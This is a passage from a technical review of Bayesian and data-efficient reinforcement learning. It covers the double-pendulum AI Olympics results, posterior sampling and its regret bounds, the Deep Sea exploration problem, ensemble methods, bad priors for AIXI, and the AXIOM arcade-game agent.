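S = c × [1 − ⅕ Σᵢ tanh(wᵢcᵢ)]

Here c is 1 if the tip is above the line at the end of a ten-second trial and 0 otherwise. The five cᵢ are the swing-up time, the energy, the torque, the unevenness of the torque and the joint speeds. The weights wᵢ put them on a common scale, and tanh turns each into a penalty between 0 and 1. A swing-up that takes two seconds loses about 0.06 points for time, while a failed one scores 0. On hardware, each controller got ten trials, with random, unannounced bursts of torque at both joints.

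The organisers computed a separate robustness score in simulation. They changed the pendulum's physical parameters without giving the controller the new values, added noise to the velocity measurements and the torque, distorted the motor's response, delayed the signals and applied random pushes. The score is the share of swing-ups that still succeeded, averaged over these six tests, so it measures one kind of generalisation. Neither score accounts for how much data a controller needed, how easily a person can understand it or how often it breaks a safety limit.

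### How MC-PILCO works

MC-PILCO uses the same learning loop as PILCO and also has a Gaussian process model. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021) tested a version of it on two real machines, a pendulum on a rotating arm and a plate that tilts to keep a ball near its centre. Turcato, Dalla Libera and colleagues describe the contest version in *Learning control of underactuated double pendulum with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

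Its model predicts only the change in each joint's velocity. The new angle follows by simple arithmetic, assuming constant acceleration within each time step. This builds in a little mechanics and reduces the number of Gaussian processes needed for the double pendulum from four to two.

To evaluate a policy, MC-PILCO draws particles from the distribution over starting states. It samples each particle's next state from the Gaussian process, repeats this to the end of the trial, and averages the cost over the particles. Unlike PILCO's single Gaussian, the particles can represent swing-ups in both directions. The optimiser then follows the gradient of the average cost, the kind of gradient that Parmas and colleagues had found unreliable. MC-PILCO also applies dropout to the policy's parameters, which helps the optimiser escape poor solutions.

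Particles also work with any kernel, whereas PILCO's exact formulas limit which kernels can be used. *Model-based Policy Search for Partially Measurable Systems* (2021) found that more structured kernels made a variant of MC-PILCO more data-efficient. That gain came from a better prior, as it did with the deep Gaussian processes on half-cheetah.

For the simulated stage in 2024, the team also used the pendulum's equations of motion as the mean of the prior, so the model only had to learn the equations' errors from the data. For the hardware stage, they subjected each particle to random pushes from the distribution that the organisers would use. The policy is a radial basis function network, as in PILCO. Its parameters stay fixed during the trials, so MC-PILCO does Bayesian updating only during training.

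### Three neural rivals

AR-EAPO, a model-free method from a team at Korea University, extends PPO. It maximises the average reward over an endless run, plus a bonus for varied actions. During training, this bonus makes it worthwhile to let the pendulum fall from the top and swing it up again, so the network practises from many states. Wiebe and colleagues attribute its robustness to this variety.

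EvolSAC first trains a neural network with Soft Actor-Critic, using a hand-designed reward based on the pendulum's energy. An evolutionary algorithm then makes small random changes to the network's weights and favours those that raise the contest score. *AI Olympics challenge with Evolutionary Soft Actor Critic* (Calì, Sinigaglia and colleagues, 2024) reports that this second stage raised the simulated performance score only from 0.504 to 0.524 on the acrobot and from 0.567 to 0.596 on the pendubot. The first controller was not robust enough on the real machine, so the team retrained it with randomly varied physics.

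HistorySAC gives Soft Actor-Critic the last eleven velocity measurements as well as the current state. How heavy the links are is hard to infer from one transition but easier from a longer sequence. The team also recorded real swings and searched for physical parameters that made the simulator reproduce them. They then trained the policy on several of the resulting sets, so that it would not depend on any one being right. This is a little like the ensemble in PETS, although the parameter sets have no probabilities attached.

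The organisers report how long each method took to train and how much time on the real machine it used:

| 2024 entrant | Data from the real machine | Training time | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO | 30–40 s | 3–4 hours | 33 |
| AR-EAPO | none | about 100 minutes | 500 |
| EvolSAC | none | about 16 hours | 500 |
| HistorySAC | 15 s | 3–4 hours | 500 |

AR-EAPO needed about 20 million simulated steps. At 500 decisions per second, that is roughly 11 hours of simulated time, at least 1,000 times MC-PILCO's 30 to 40 seconds. The ratio rises to at least 15,000 when counted in steps, because MC-PILCO makes far fewer decisions per second.

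If only real data count, AR-EAPO is more data-efficient than MC-PILCO, because it used none. But its simulator needed accurate physical parameters, which the organisers had estimated from the real pendulum and given to every team. This contest supplied a good simulator, whereas MC-PILCO's low data needs are most valuable when none exists.

### The 2023 and 2024 results

The MC-PILCO team won both categories in 2023, according to DFKI. Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Athletic Intelligence*, report that MC-PILCO succeeded in all ten hardware trials on each machine. The runner-up, described in *Solving the swing-up and balance task for the Acrobot and Pendubot* (2023), used Soft Actor-Critic for the swing-up and a classical linear controller for balancing. This combination succeeded in four of ten trials on the pendubot and none on the acrobot.

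This result does not isolate the effect of Bayesian inference, because the MC-PILCO team retrained their policy on the real pendulum, while the runners-up trained only in simulation with added noise. Both teams had up to 20 hours of remote access to the hardware, but MC-PILCO was much better suited to learning from the few trials possible in that time.

The organisers also ran a baseline that used no learning. It calculated a swing-up in advance from the equations of motion and used feedback to stay close to it. On the acrobot it scored 0.821, just above MC-PILCO's 0.817. On the pendubot it scored only 0.547, compared with MC-PILCO's 0.839, so good equations did not guarantee a good controller.

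In 2024 all four finalists used reinforcement learning. The scoring formula had changed, so these numbers are not comparable with those from 2023:

| 2024 entrant | Acrobot: simulated robustness | Acrobot: hardware score (successes) | Pendubot: simulated robustness | Pendubot: hardware score (successes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 0.36 (10 of 10) | 0.61 | 0.64 (10 of 10) |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 0.34 (8 of 10) | 0.91 | 0.65 (10 of 10) |
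| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 0.03 (1 of 10) | 0.77 | 0.34 (7 of 10) |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0.00 (0 of 10) | 0.79 | 0.07 (2 of 10) |

DFKI (2024) lists AR-EAPO as the pendubot winner and MC-PILCO as the acrobot winner. Turcato, Calì and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that MC-PILCO won the first two editions, but it won only three of the four category titles. The margins in 2024 were 0.01 and 0.02 over ten trials, too small to show that either method is better.

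MC-PILCO had the lowest robustness score on both machines, yet it was the only entrant to succeed in all 20 hardware trials. Wiebe and colleagues explain that in simulation MC-PILCO learned from a single version of the pendulum, and the robustness tests then changed that pendulum without letting it retrain. Its Gaussian process represented uncertainty about the original pendulum, which helped little after the change. On hardware, it could learn from the machine it would control. These results count against the claim that Bayesian agents generalise better, but they support the claim that such agents can adapt with little data.

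AR-EAPO went straight from simulation to hardware and did about as well as MC-PILCO, so good results on this machine required neither Bayesian inference nor training on the real pendulum. The other two networks transferred badly, although the EvolSAC team could not attend to fine-tune their controller on site. The published results for 2023 and 2024 don't include a version of MC-PILCO without its uncertainty estimates, so they can't show how much of its success came from Bayesian averaging.

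### 2025: from any starting position

The first two editions always started with the pendulum hanging still, so a controller could do well by learning one good swing-up. In 2025 the controller had to recover from any position. Under the rules in DFKI's *3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025* (2025), the organisers switched the controller off for up to a second at up to 15 random moments in a 60-second run and drove the pendulum to a random state. The score was the fraction of the 60 seconds that the tip spent above the line.

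In *Average-Reward Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Global Policy in Double Pendulum Tasks*, Choe, Choi and Kim (2025) tested the 2024 controllers on the new task in simulation. Their AR-EAPO scored an average of 0.367 on the acrobot and 0.647 on the pendubot, while MC-PILCO averaged 0.037 and 0.060. Half of the MC-PILCO runs ended in numerical errors, but the rest still scored only about 0.1. AR-EAPO's neural policy generalised much better here, probably because it had trained from many states, whereas MC-PILCO had trained only on swing-ups from the hanging position.

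Both teams then retrained for the new task. Choe and colleagues used widely scattered starting states and 30 million simulated steps per run, which raised their averages to 0.667 and 0.752. Turcato and colleagues trained MC-PILCO for 20 episodes and gradually widened the range of starting positions. It scored 0.468 on the simulated pendubot, compared with 0.1 when it trained on the full range from the start. The model and inference method were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from widening the range gradually.

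The winning entry did not learn at all. Burchard and Stark (2025), in *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem*, used model predictive control, the replanning method that Kamthe and Deisenroth had combined with a Gaussian process. They replaced the learned model with the known equations of motion:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ = τ_g(q) + Bu

Here q contains the two joint angles, and q̇ and q̈ are their velocities and accelerations. M describes the links' inertia, C describes the forces that arise from their rotation, τ_g is the effect of gravity, and u is the motor torque. B selects the driven joint. The controller plans the torques half a second ahead. To keep up with the pendulum, it runs only one round of optimisation per step and does much of the calculation before the next measurement arrives.

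DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results* gives these average scores on hardware:

| Controller | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Burchard and Stark's controller | Model predictive control | 0.755 |
| AR-EAPO | Model-free neural policy | 0.616 |
| MC-PILCO | Policy trained on a Gaussian process model | 0.566 |
| VIMPPI | Model predictive control | 0.364 |

Burchard and Stark also won the pendubot category. A planner suits this task because it calculates a new plan from wherever the pendulum is, whereas a learned policy depends on having been trained from similar states. Both winners worked at DFKI, so they may have known the machine unusually well, although every team had the same equations and measured parameters.

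VIMPPI finished last even though it was also a model predictive planner, so the quality of the planner mattered as well as the equations. DFKI lists more swing-ups for it than for any other controller but the least time above the line, so it apparently had more trouble staying up than swinging up.

### 2026: no parameters supplied

The organisers made the 2026 edition harder for planners. Teams worked over the internet on new, smaller pendulums. According to DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* (2026), the teams received no physical parameters. Model predictive control won again, though this time DFKI named a single winning team and gave no category titles.

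*Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis, 2026) describes the winning controller. Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis wrote down the standard equations with friction terms and estimated the masses, lengths, inertias and friction coefficients from the hardware. In their own tests, the controller swung the pendubot up in all ten undisturbed runs and kept it upright for a median of 92.5% of each minute. On the acrobot, the controller also succeeded every time without disturbances, but only seven times in ten with them. The acrobot also needed a small friction-cancelling torque at the passive joint, which the original rules had banned for the evaluation.

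The other finalist, *System Identification and acados-Based NMPC for Swing-Up Control* (2026), used the same general approach, so the 2026 final did not compare planners with learning methods. The evidence that planning beats both kinds of learning on this task comes mainly from 2025, when, with good equations available, neither the Bayesian nor the neural learner came first.

The equations are very strong built-in knowledge. They reduce the problem of learning how the pendulum moves to estimating eleven numbers, whereas a Gaussian process with a general-purpose kernel has to learn whole functions. A designer could also combine model predictive control with Bayesian inference by putting a probability distribution over those eleven numbers and planning with it. Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis won without doing this, using a single best estimate of each number.

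The original plan for 2026 would have come closer to measuring data efficiency. In the final, each controller would have had 300 seconds to adapt to a pendulum with different masses or lengths and keep it upright, so every second spent collecting data would have lowered its score. The organisers dropped the change of pendulum after teams struggled in the qualifying round.

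## Posterior sampling: how uncertainty guides exploration

PILCO's cost function measured how far the pendulum was from a given target. In many tasks the agent gets no such guidance and has to find the reward before it can learn how to reach it. It must keep choosing between actions that already work and ones it hasn't tried. This is the exploration problem, the source of the strongest theoretical argument that Bayesian agents need less data.

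Many neural agents explore with a rule called epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally picks one at random. The random choices don't depend on what the agent has learned. An agent using posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, instead draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and picks the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933.

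If the robot with the pessimistic prior about its new grip is greedy, it never goes back to that grip. Under posterior sampling, it draws a success rate for the new grip from its posterior, Beta(5, 8), before each grasp and uses the grip if the draw exceeds 0.6, the success rate of the old one. That happens about once in 17 grasps. If the new grip is good, these occasional tries shift the posterior upward until the robot switches to it, and if it is bad, the tries become rarer.

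### One sampled world per episode

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) applies this idea to whole worlds instead of single actions. Malcolm Strens proposed it in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved the first bound on how much reward it loses while learning. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw one world model, a full set of transition probabilities and rewards, from the posterior.
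2. Compute the best policy for that model.
3. Follow the policy for a whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with everything observed.

When there are few states, the prior over transitions is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. As with the grasps, updating it only requires counting.

The bound concerns regret, which is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policies the agent followed, added up over all episodes:

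E[Regret(T)] = O(τS √(AT log(SAT)))

T is the total number of time steps, τ the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. E is an average over chance events and worlds drawn from the prior. O(...) means "at most a constant times". Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring the logarithm, four times as much experience doubles the total regret, so the average loss per step halves.

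The proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the true world and the sampled world have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable reward is on average the same in both. The agent's expected regret therefore equals the average amount by which the sampled world overstates the reward of the policy the agent will follow. That overstatement comes from errors in the sampled model at the states the agent visits. So an agent that is losing reward is also visiting states it understands poorly and collecting the data that will correct its model.

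After n visits to a state-action pair, the error in its transition probabilities is around √(S/n). Adding these errors over T steps and all SA pairs gives roughly S√(AT), and each error can affect up to τ steps of reward.

The bound is very loose in practice. Osband and colleagues tested PSRL on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming downstream earns a small reward and struggling upstream eventually earns a large one. PSRL's regret over 10,000 steps was 69. With the constant from the proof, the bound is about 318,000, although no agent can lose more than 10,000 in that time. The bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 16 million steps.

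UCRL2, a non-Bayesian algorithm with a similar bound, had a regret of 1,260 on the same task. UCRL2 also tracks uncertainty, but assumes that every poorly understood action is as good as the data allow. Osband and colleagues argue that this is too conservative because it allows for the worst error at every state at once.

Later proofs tightened the bound. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed a factor of √S from it for any prior. The new bound matches, up to logarithmic factors, the best rate any algorithm can guarantee when the environment's rules may change at each step of an episode. But they note that carefully designed non-Bayesian algorithms had already reached the optimal worst-case rate. The theory therefore supports using uncertainty to guide exploration rather than exploring at random, but it does not show that the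 agent has to be Bayesian.

### Deep Sea

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a problem called Deep Sea that makes it easy to calculate how inefficient random exploration is. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N by N grid. At each step it falls one row and moves left or right. In the version used in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and the only reward, worth 1, is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right every time. The action that moves the agent right varies randomly from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action.

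An agent that moves at random has a 1 in 2^N chance of finding the reward in any episode. For N = 20, it needs about a million episodes on average. An epsilon-greedy agent can do worse, because it first learns that moving right is penalised and then mostly moves left.

There is much less to learn than this suggests. The agent can reach N(N + 1)/2 cells and has two actions in each, so there are only N(N + 1) individual facts about what an action does:

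| Grid side N | Possible sequences of moves | Cell-action pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 110 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 420 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 2,550 |

PSRL learns these facts one by one and combines them by planning. While a cell is unexplored, some sampled worlds put a large reward there. When the agent samples one of these worlds, it plans a complete route to the cell and accepts the small penalties along the way. If the reward is absent, it rules out that possibility, and it then samples another world. The number of episodes needed grows as a polynomial in N instead of doubling with each extra row.

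Posterior sampling works well on Deep Sea, but so do other ways of using uncertainty. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) confirmed in experiments that posterior sampling copes well with large grids. K-learning, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions instead of sampling a world, also coped well. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) describes a method that keeps the same posterior as PSRL but plans with its mean, and this method matched or beat PSRL at every grid size tested.

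### Neural networks that borrow the idea

PSRL needs an exact posterior and an exact plan, which are feasible only in small environments. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) adapts PSRL to DQN, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. The adapted network has several output branches, or "heads", each with its own estimates. The agent picks one head at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The heads serve as samples from a posterior, although the method doesn't apply Bayes' rule.

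On chain problems that require a long run of correct moves, only this version scaled well. A copy that picked a new head at every step failed on long chains, as did one that combined the heads' choices. Both had the same network, so having several heads was not enough, and the agent also had to follow one head long enough to reach somewhere new.

The exponential advantage on Deep Sea is real, but the problem was designed to produce it, and the gain was much smaller on 49 Atari games. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores there about 30% sooner than ordinary DQN, with similar peak scores. Osband and colleagues point out that many Atari games give small rewards along the way, so random exploration works fairly well.

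The heads were also less like posterior samples than the name suggests. In a statistical bootstrap, each head would train on a different random subset of the data. For Atari, Osband and colleagues trained every head on all the data, after finding that the amount of sharing made little difference. The heads differed because they started from different random weights and each trained towards its own targets.

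This diversity can disappear if the agent has seen no reward, because all the heads may learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to explore. Osband and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with randomised prior functions. Each member of an ensemble adds the output of a trained network to that of a second network with fixed random weights. Training makes the sum fit the data, so the members' predictions agree in familiar states. In unfamiliar states the fixed networks keep the predictions different, and some members predict rewards that lead the agent to explore. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

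Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 networks on grids up to N = 60. Only the version with fixed random networks scaled well, with learning time growing roughly as N³. It outperformed both an ensemble without them and one that pulled each network's weights towards their random starting values. The random networks contained no knowledge of Deep Sea, so the designer's knowledge of the task can't explain the advantage. The researchers are neutral on whether the effect counts as Bayesian.

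They also ran a cart-pole swing-up in which the agent earned reward only while the pole was upright, balanced and centred, and was penalised for moving the cart. The ensemble with random priors learned the task, while the other methods never earned a positive reward. PILCO had solved a swing-up with far less data, but its cost function gave the optimiser much more guidance.

Some popular ways of estimating uncertainty failed these tests. Dropout, which Gal and colleagues had used in their network version of PILCO, performed poorly on the grid. With a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the spread of predictions unchanged, so the agent cannot distinguish something it has seen once from something it has seen a thousand times. Many variational methods train the value of one state to match the value of the next by minimising squared error, which can leave no uncertainty in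 the first state even when the next is very uncertain. On Deep Sea, uncertainty about the far corner would then never reach the start, where the agent decides whether to head there.

### Deep networks and language models since 2025

Large ensembles require a lot of computation, so recent work tries to avoid them. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) puts the prior on the distribution that generates the data instead of on the network's parameters. Before each episode, the method randomly weights the real observations, adds imaginary ones drawn from the prior, and trains a single network on the result. The network stays fixed during the episode. As real data accumulate, the imaginary observations have less influence.

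This agent solved Deep Sea up to N = 50, and the data it needed grew roughly as N^1.45, so doubling the side of the grid required about 2.7 times as much. Part of the improvement over the N³ growth of randomised priors may come from the imaginary observations, which let a designer build in knowledge of the task. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that representing uncertainty in deep networks and passing it from state to state is still difficult. Its algorithm, DEVOTE, includes several fixes for these problems and beat strong exploration methods on challenging benchmarks.

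Language models can also carry out the steps of PSRL. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) gave each step to a separate model. One proposes a plausible world based on a written summary of what the agent knows, another acts as if that world were real, and a third revises the summary after the episode. Arumugam and Griffiths acknowledge that the summary is not a true posterior. The agent explored more effectively than three other language-model agent designs on Wordle and on a task that allowed eight attempts to open a lock with 720 possible codes.

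The results depended heavily on the language model. On a three-state RiverSwim, the agent failed with GPT-4o but matched ordinary PSRL with o1-mini. The agent again had trouble planning on a longer river. Both models are now old, and Arumugam and Griffiths acknowledge that future models may explore well without this structure.

The agent's prior mattered too. On a customer service task, GPT-4o supplied the prior by listing possible causes of the customer's problem, but the list sometimes left out the real one. With this prior, the agent did not clearly beat the other designs, but it did far better than them when Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the real cause. This gave the agent information that the others lacked, so the improvement cannot all be credited to posterior sampling.

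Robots that follow written instructions can explore in a similar way. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) varies the robot's instruction to change its whole course of behaviour, and uses a vision-language model to refine the choice of instructions based on the results. The paper explicitly compares its method to PSRL, though the agent samples instructions instead of models of the world.

### Why agents can't compute the best exploration

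PSRL only approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, which is intractable to compute because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. With two actions and two possible outcomes for each, an agent looking 20 steps ahead would have to consider 4²⁰, or about a trillion, sequences. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that exact solutions exist only for very simple problems, and that direct approximations can fail badly if they run out of computation.

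One of their examples is simple enough to solve by hand. The agent has N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N always give slightly less. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. If there are many rounds, the best plan is to try action 2 once. The regret is 0 if the reward is +2 and 3 if it is −2, so the average regret is 1.5.

Posterior sampling tries action 2 with probability ½ in each round until it learns the action's reward. If the reward is +2, the agent wastes one round on average, for an expected regret of 1. If the reward is −2, the agent eventually tries the action, for a regret of 3. The average regret is 2, so the simpler method adds only half a point of regret here.

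The loss can be greater when an action is useful only for the information it provides. Suppose a robot can stop to read a map, which earns no reward. PSRL plans as if one sampled world were the true one, and in that world the robot already knows the way, so it never reads the map. An active inference agent could, because it scores plans partly by the information it expects them to provide.

Even sampling from the posterior can be difficult. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) compared exact sampling with a standard approximate method on a Deep Sea grid of depth 5. At the tighter setting tested, the approximate sampler did not reliably identify the best policy. Such a grid has only 32 sequences of moves, so random search would find the reward quickly.

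### Control as inference

"Control as inference", or "RL as inference", is a popular shortcut that appears Bayesian but loses the exploration benefit of posterior sampling. It treats choosing an action as inferring which action is probably optimal. It makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × expected reward), where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent favours higher rewards. This approach leads to algorithms such as soft Q-learning and Soft Actor-Critic. Several AI Olympics teams used Soft Actor-Critic.

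O'Donoghue and colleagues object that an average reward does not show how uncertain the agent is. In their example, action 2 has an expected reward of 0, because +2 and −2 cancel out, while every other action has an expected reward of about 1. With 100 actions and β = 5, soft Q-learning picks action 2 about once in 15,000 rounds.

K-learning corrects this by averaging after taking the exponential instead of before. Action 2 then gets a weight of (e¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁰)/2, or about 11,000, compared with about 148 for each of the others. The agent picks it 43% of the time. The regrets that O'Donoghue and colleagues report for the example are:

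| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.5 |
| Posterior sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | grows at least in proportion to the number of actions |

On Deep Sea, soft Q-learning failed to scale whether it used a table of values or a neural network, whereas posterior sampling and K-learning succeeded with both. Soft methods are still popular because they are easy to implement and work very well when exploration is not the main difficulty. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the flaw in their review and cite K-learning as a remedy. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) presents a more general remedy that includes K-learning as a special case. So describing a method as probabilistic inference does not ensure that it uses the agent's uncertainty about the world.

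### When the prior is wrong

The regret bound is an average over worlds drawn from the prior, so it can be very weak for any particular world. The 2013 proof extends to a class of worlds that is unlikely under the prior, but the bound must be divided by the prior probability of that class. The guarantee is a thousand times weaker for a class with a probability of one in a thousand, and there is no guarantee for a class with a probability of zero. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) proves a near-optimal worst-case bound, but for a modified algorithm.

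A bad prior can be far more damaging to an agent that plans by exact Bayesian reasoning. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI always takes the Bayes-optimal action under a prior that gives some probability to every computable environment, and more to those with shorter descriptions. But description length depends on the programming language, and the paper shows that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad.

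A dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy, such as "always turn left". It assigns most of its probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. Suppose this world has a probability of 91%, an ordinary mixture of worlds has the other 9%, and future reward is on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent then expects at most 0.09 from deviating, so it keeps turning left as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

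More data don't help, because as long as the agent obeys, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so the 91% never changes. The pessimistic prior about the mug led to the same problem, but here the agent does take the value of information into account and judges the possible punishment too great to justify finding out.

The theorem applies to Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general if the designer can weight the prior freely. An important exception is certain worlds where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, provided it looks further and further ahead. Leike and Hutter regard the priors in their proofs as unnatural, so the theorem does not imply that real agents will behave this way, but it does mean that Bayesian reasoning cannot guarantee good behaviour without a reasonable prior.

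Extra exploration reduces the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions posterior sampling as one remedy. With the 91% prior, a posterior-sampling agent would draw a world other than the punishing one about once in 11 episodes, and might then try something new. In PSRL's setting, a disastrous attempt lasts only one episode, but a robot that breaks itself cannot start again. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, a version of AIXI that explores enough to overcome any such prior, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

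## AXIOM: learning arcade games in 10,000 steps

AXIOM (Active eXpanding Inference with Object-centric Models) is a Bayesian agent that learns simple arcade games from screen pixels, without a neural network. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), most of them at the company VERSES AI, introduced it in *AXIOM*. They gave it 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. VERSES's own article, *AXIOM*, equates 10,000 steps to about 12 minutes of human play. In most of the games, AXIOM outscored two neural agents known for learning from little data.

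PILCO received the position and speed of its cart and pole directly, whereas AXIOM has to find the objects in each image. But AXIOM's designers built in the assumptions that objects move in simple ways and affect each other only at close range. They also designed the games, which fit those assumptions. AXIOM's lead could therefore come from Bayesian inference, from the built-in assumptions or from the choice of games.

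### Four mixture models

A mixture model describes data as a set of clusters, called components, each with its own probability distribution. AXIOM uses four:

| Mixture model | What it groups | What a component represents | Maximum number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | Pixels | One object | 32 |
| Identity | Objects | A type of object | 32 |
| Transition | Movements | A motion pattern, such as falling | 500 |
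| Recurrent | Situations | What tends to happen in a situation | 5,000 |

The slot mixture turns each frame into a list of objects. A frame has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels, and AXIOM describes each pixel by its colour and position. It models each object as a Gaussian whose centre gives the object's position and colour and whose spread gives its width and height, and assigns each pixel to the object whose Gaussian predicts it best. AXIOM then describes each object with ten numbers: its position, velocity, colour, width and height, and how long it has been out of sight.

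The identity mixture groups objects with similar colours and shapes into types, so what AXIOM learns about one falling rock applies to every rock.

The transition mixture is a library of motion patterns. Each pattern predicts an object's next state from its current one with a linear formula:

x_{t+1} = D x_t + b + noise

Here x_t is the object's state, and the matrix D and vector b define the pattern. A ball that flies, bounces and flies again switches between patterns. All objects share the library, so AXIOM can learn the falling pattern from one piece of fruit and reuse it for the next.

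The recurrent mixture predicts when objects switch motion patterns and when the player scores. Each component describes a typical situation by an object's type, position and velocity, the type and relative position of the nearest other object, and the player's action. It also stores the reward and the motion pattern that followed. In an example from VERSES, AXIOM can learn from one event that a ball bounces up when it hits a paddle moving left.

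AXIOM updates its posterior once per frame with a variational approximation. The updates use explicit formulas instead of gradients, and AXIOM stores no past frames. It records each motion pattern when first needed, gives it a fixed amount of noise and never revises it. Heins and colleagues therefore overstate when they call the agent "fully Bayesian", because it represents uncertainty about which pattern applies but not about the patterns themselves.

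### Adding and merging components

AXIOM starts with few components and adds more when the existing ones explain an observation badly. For each observation y, it calculates how well each component c predicts it:

ℓ_c = E[log p(y | Θ_c)]

Θ_c stands for the component's parameters, and E averages over the agent's posterior for them. AXIOM compares the best of these values with a threshold:

τ = log p₀(y) + log α

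Here p₀(y) is the probability density of y under a component with no data assigned to it, and α sets how easily the model adds components. If the highest ℓ_c is at least τ, AXIOM assigns the observation to that component and updates it. Otherwise it creates a new component, unless the mixture is already full.

For example, suppose the only existing component predicts a value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an empty component predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 10. If we ignore uncertainty about these parameters, AXIOM with α = 0.1 creates a new component for any observation more than about 3.1 from 0. With α = 1, the limit falls to about 2.2. Heins and colleagues set a threshold for each mixture by hand and used the same settings for all ten games.

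If AXIOM only added components, it would end up with thousands that each describe a single event. So every 500 frames it tries merging similar components in the recurrent mixture, a procedure called Bayesian model reduction. It generates test data from its own model and keeps a merge only if the simpler model accounts for the rewards and motion patterns in those data at least as well as the unmerged one.

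AXIOM merges components by adding their counts, much like the updates for the robot's grasps. Suppose it has missed the ball three times on the left of the screen and twice on the right, losing a point each time. With a prior count of 1 for each outcome, the left component has counts of 4 for a penalty and 1 for no penalty, while the right component has 3 and 1. AXIOM adds these and subtracts the prior that it would otherwise count twice, which gives 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 for a penalty and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for no penalty. The merged component covers the whole bottom edge, so AXIOM also predicts a penalty in the middle, where it has never missed the ball.

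### Planning for reward and information

AXIOM chooses actions by active inference, a Bayesian approach from neuroscience that scores plans by expected reward and expected gain of information. At each step it considers 512 sequences of 32 actions and simulates each one three times. The score of a sequence is the average over its simulations of

Σ_τ 0.99^τ × (r_τ + 0.1 × IG_τ)

where r_τ is the predicted reward τ steps ahead and IG_τ is the information gain, meaning how much the predicted event would change AXIOM's posterior over the recurrent mixture. An event AXIOM has seen hundreds of times would change it very little, while a new kind of event would change it a lot. With a weight of 0.1, an information gain of 10 is worth as much as one point.

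Like PETS, AXIOM replans after every action. It draws some of the next candidates from the most successful 10% of sequences and generates others at random.

### Results on ten games

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two neural agents. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a model-free agent that learns Atari games from relatively little data. DreamerV3 learns a neural world model from images and uses it to train its policy. Each agent played each game with ten random seeds. The score is the total reward over all 10,000 steps, so it includes mistakes made while learning. The table gives means and standard deviations, with the best mean in bold:

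| Game | Task | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Fly between pipes | **−90** ± 19 | **−90** ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |
| Bounce | Play a version of Pong | **27** ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 |
| Cross | Cross a busy road | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | **−27** ± 8 |
| Drive | Avoid other cars | −49 ± 4 | **−37** ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Explode | Catch falling bombs | **180** ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
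| Fruits | Catch fruit, dodge rocks | **182** ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 |
| Gold | Collect coins, avoid dogs | **190** ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Hunt | Collect items, avoid obstacles | **206** ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
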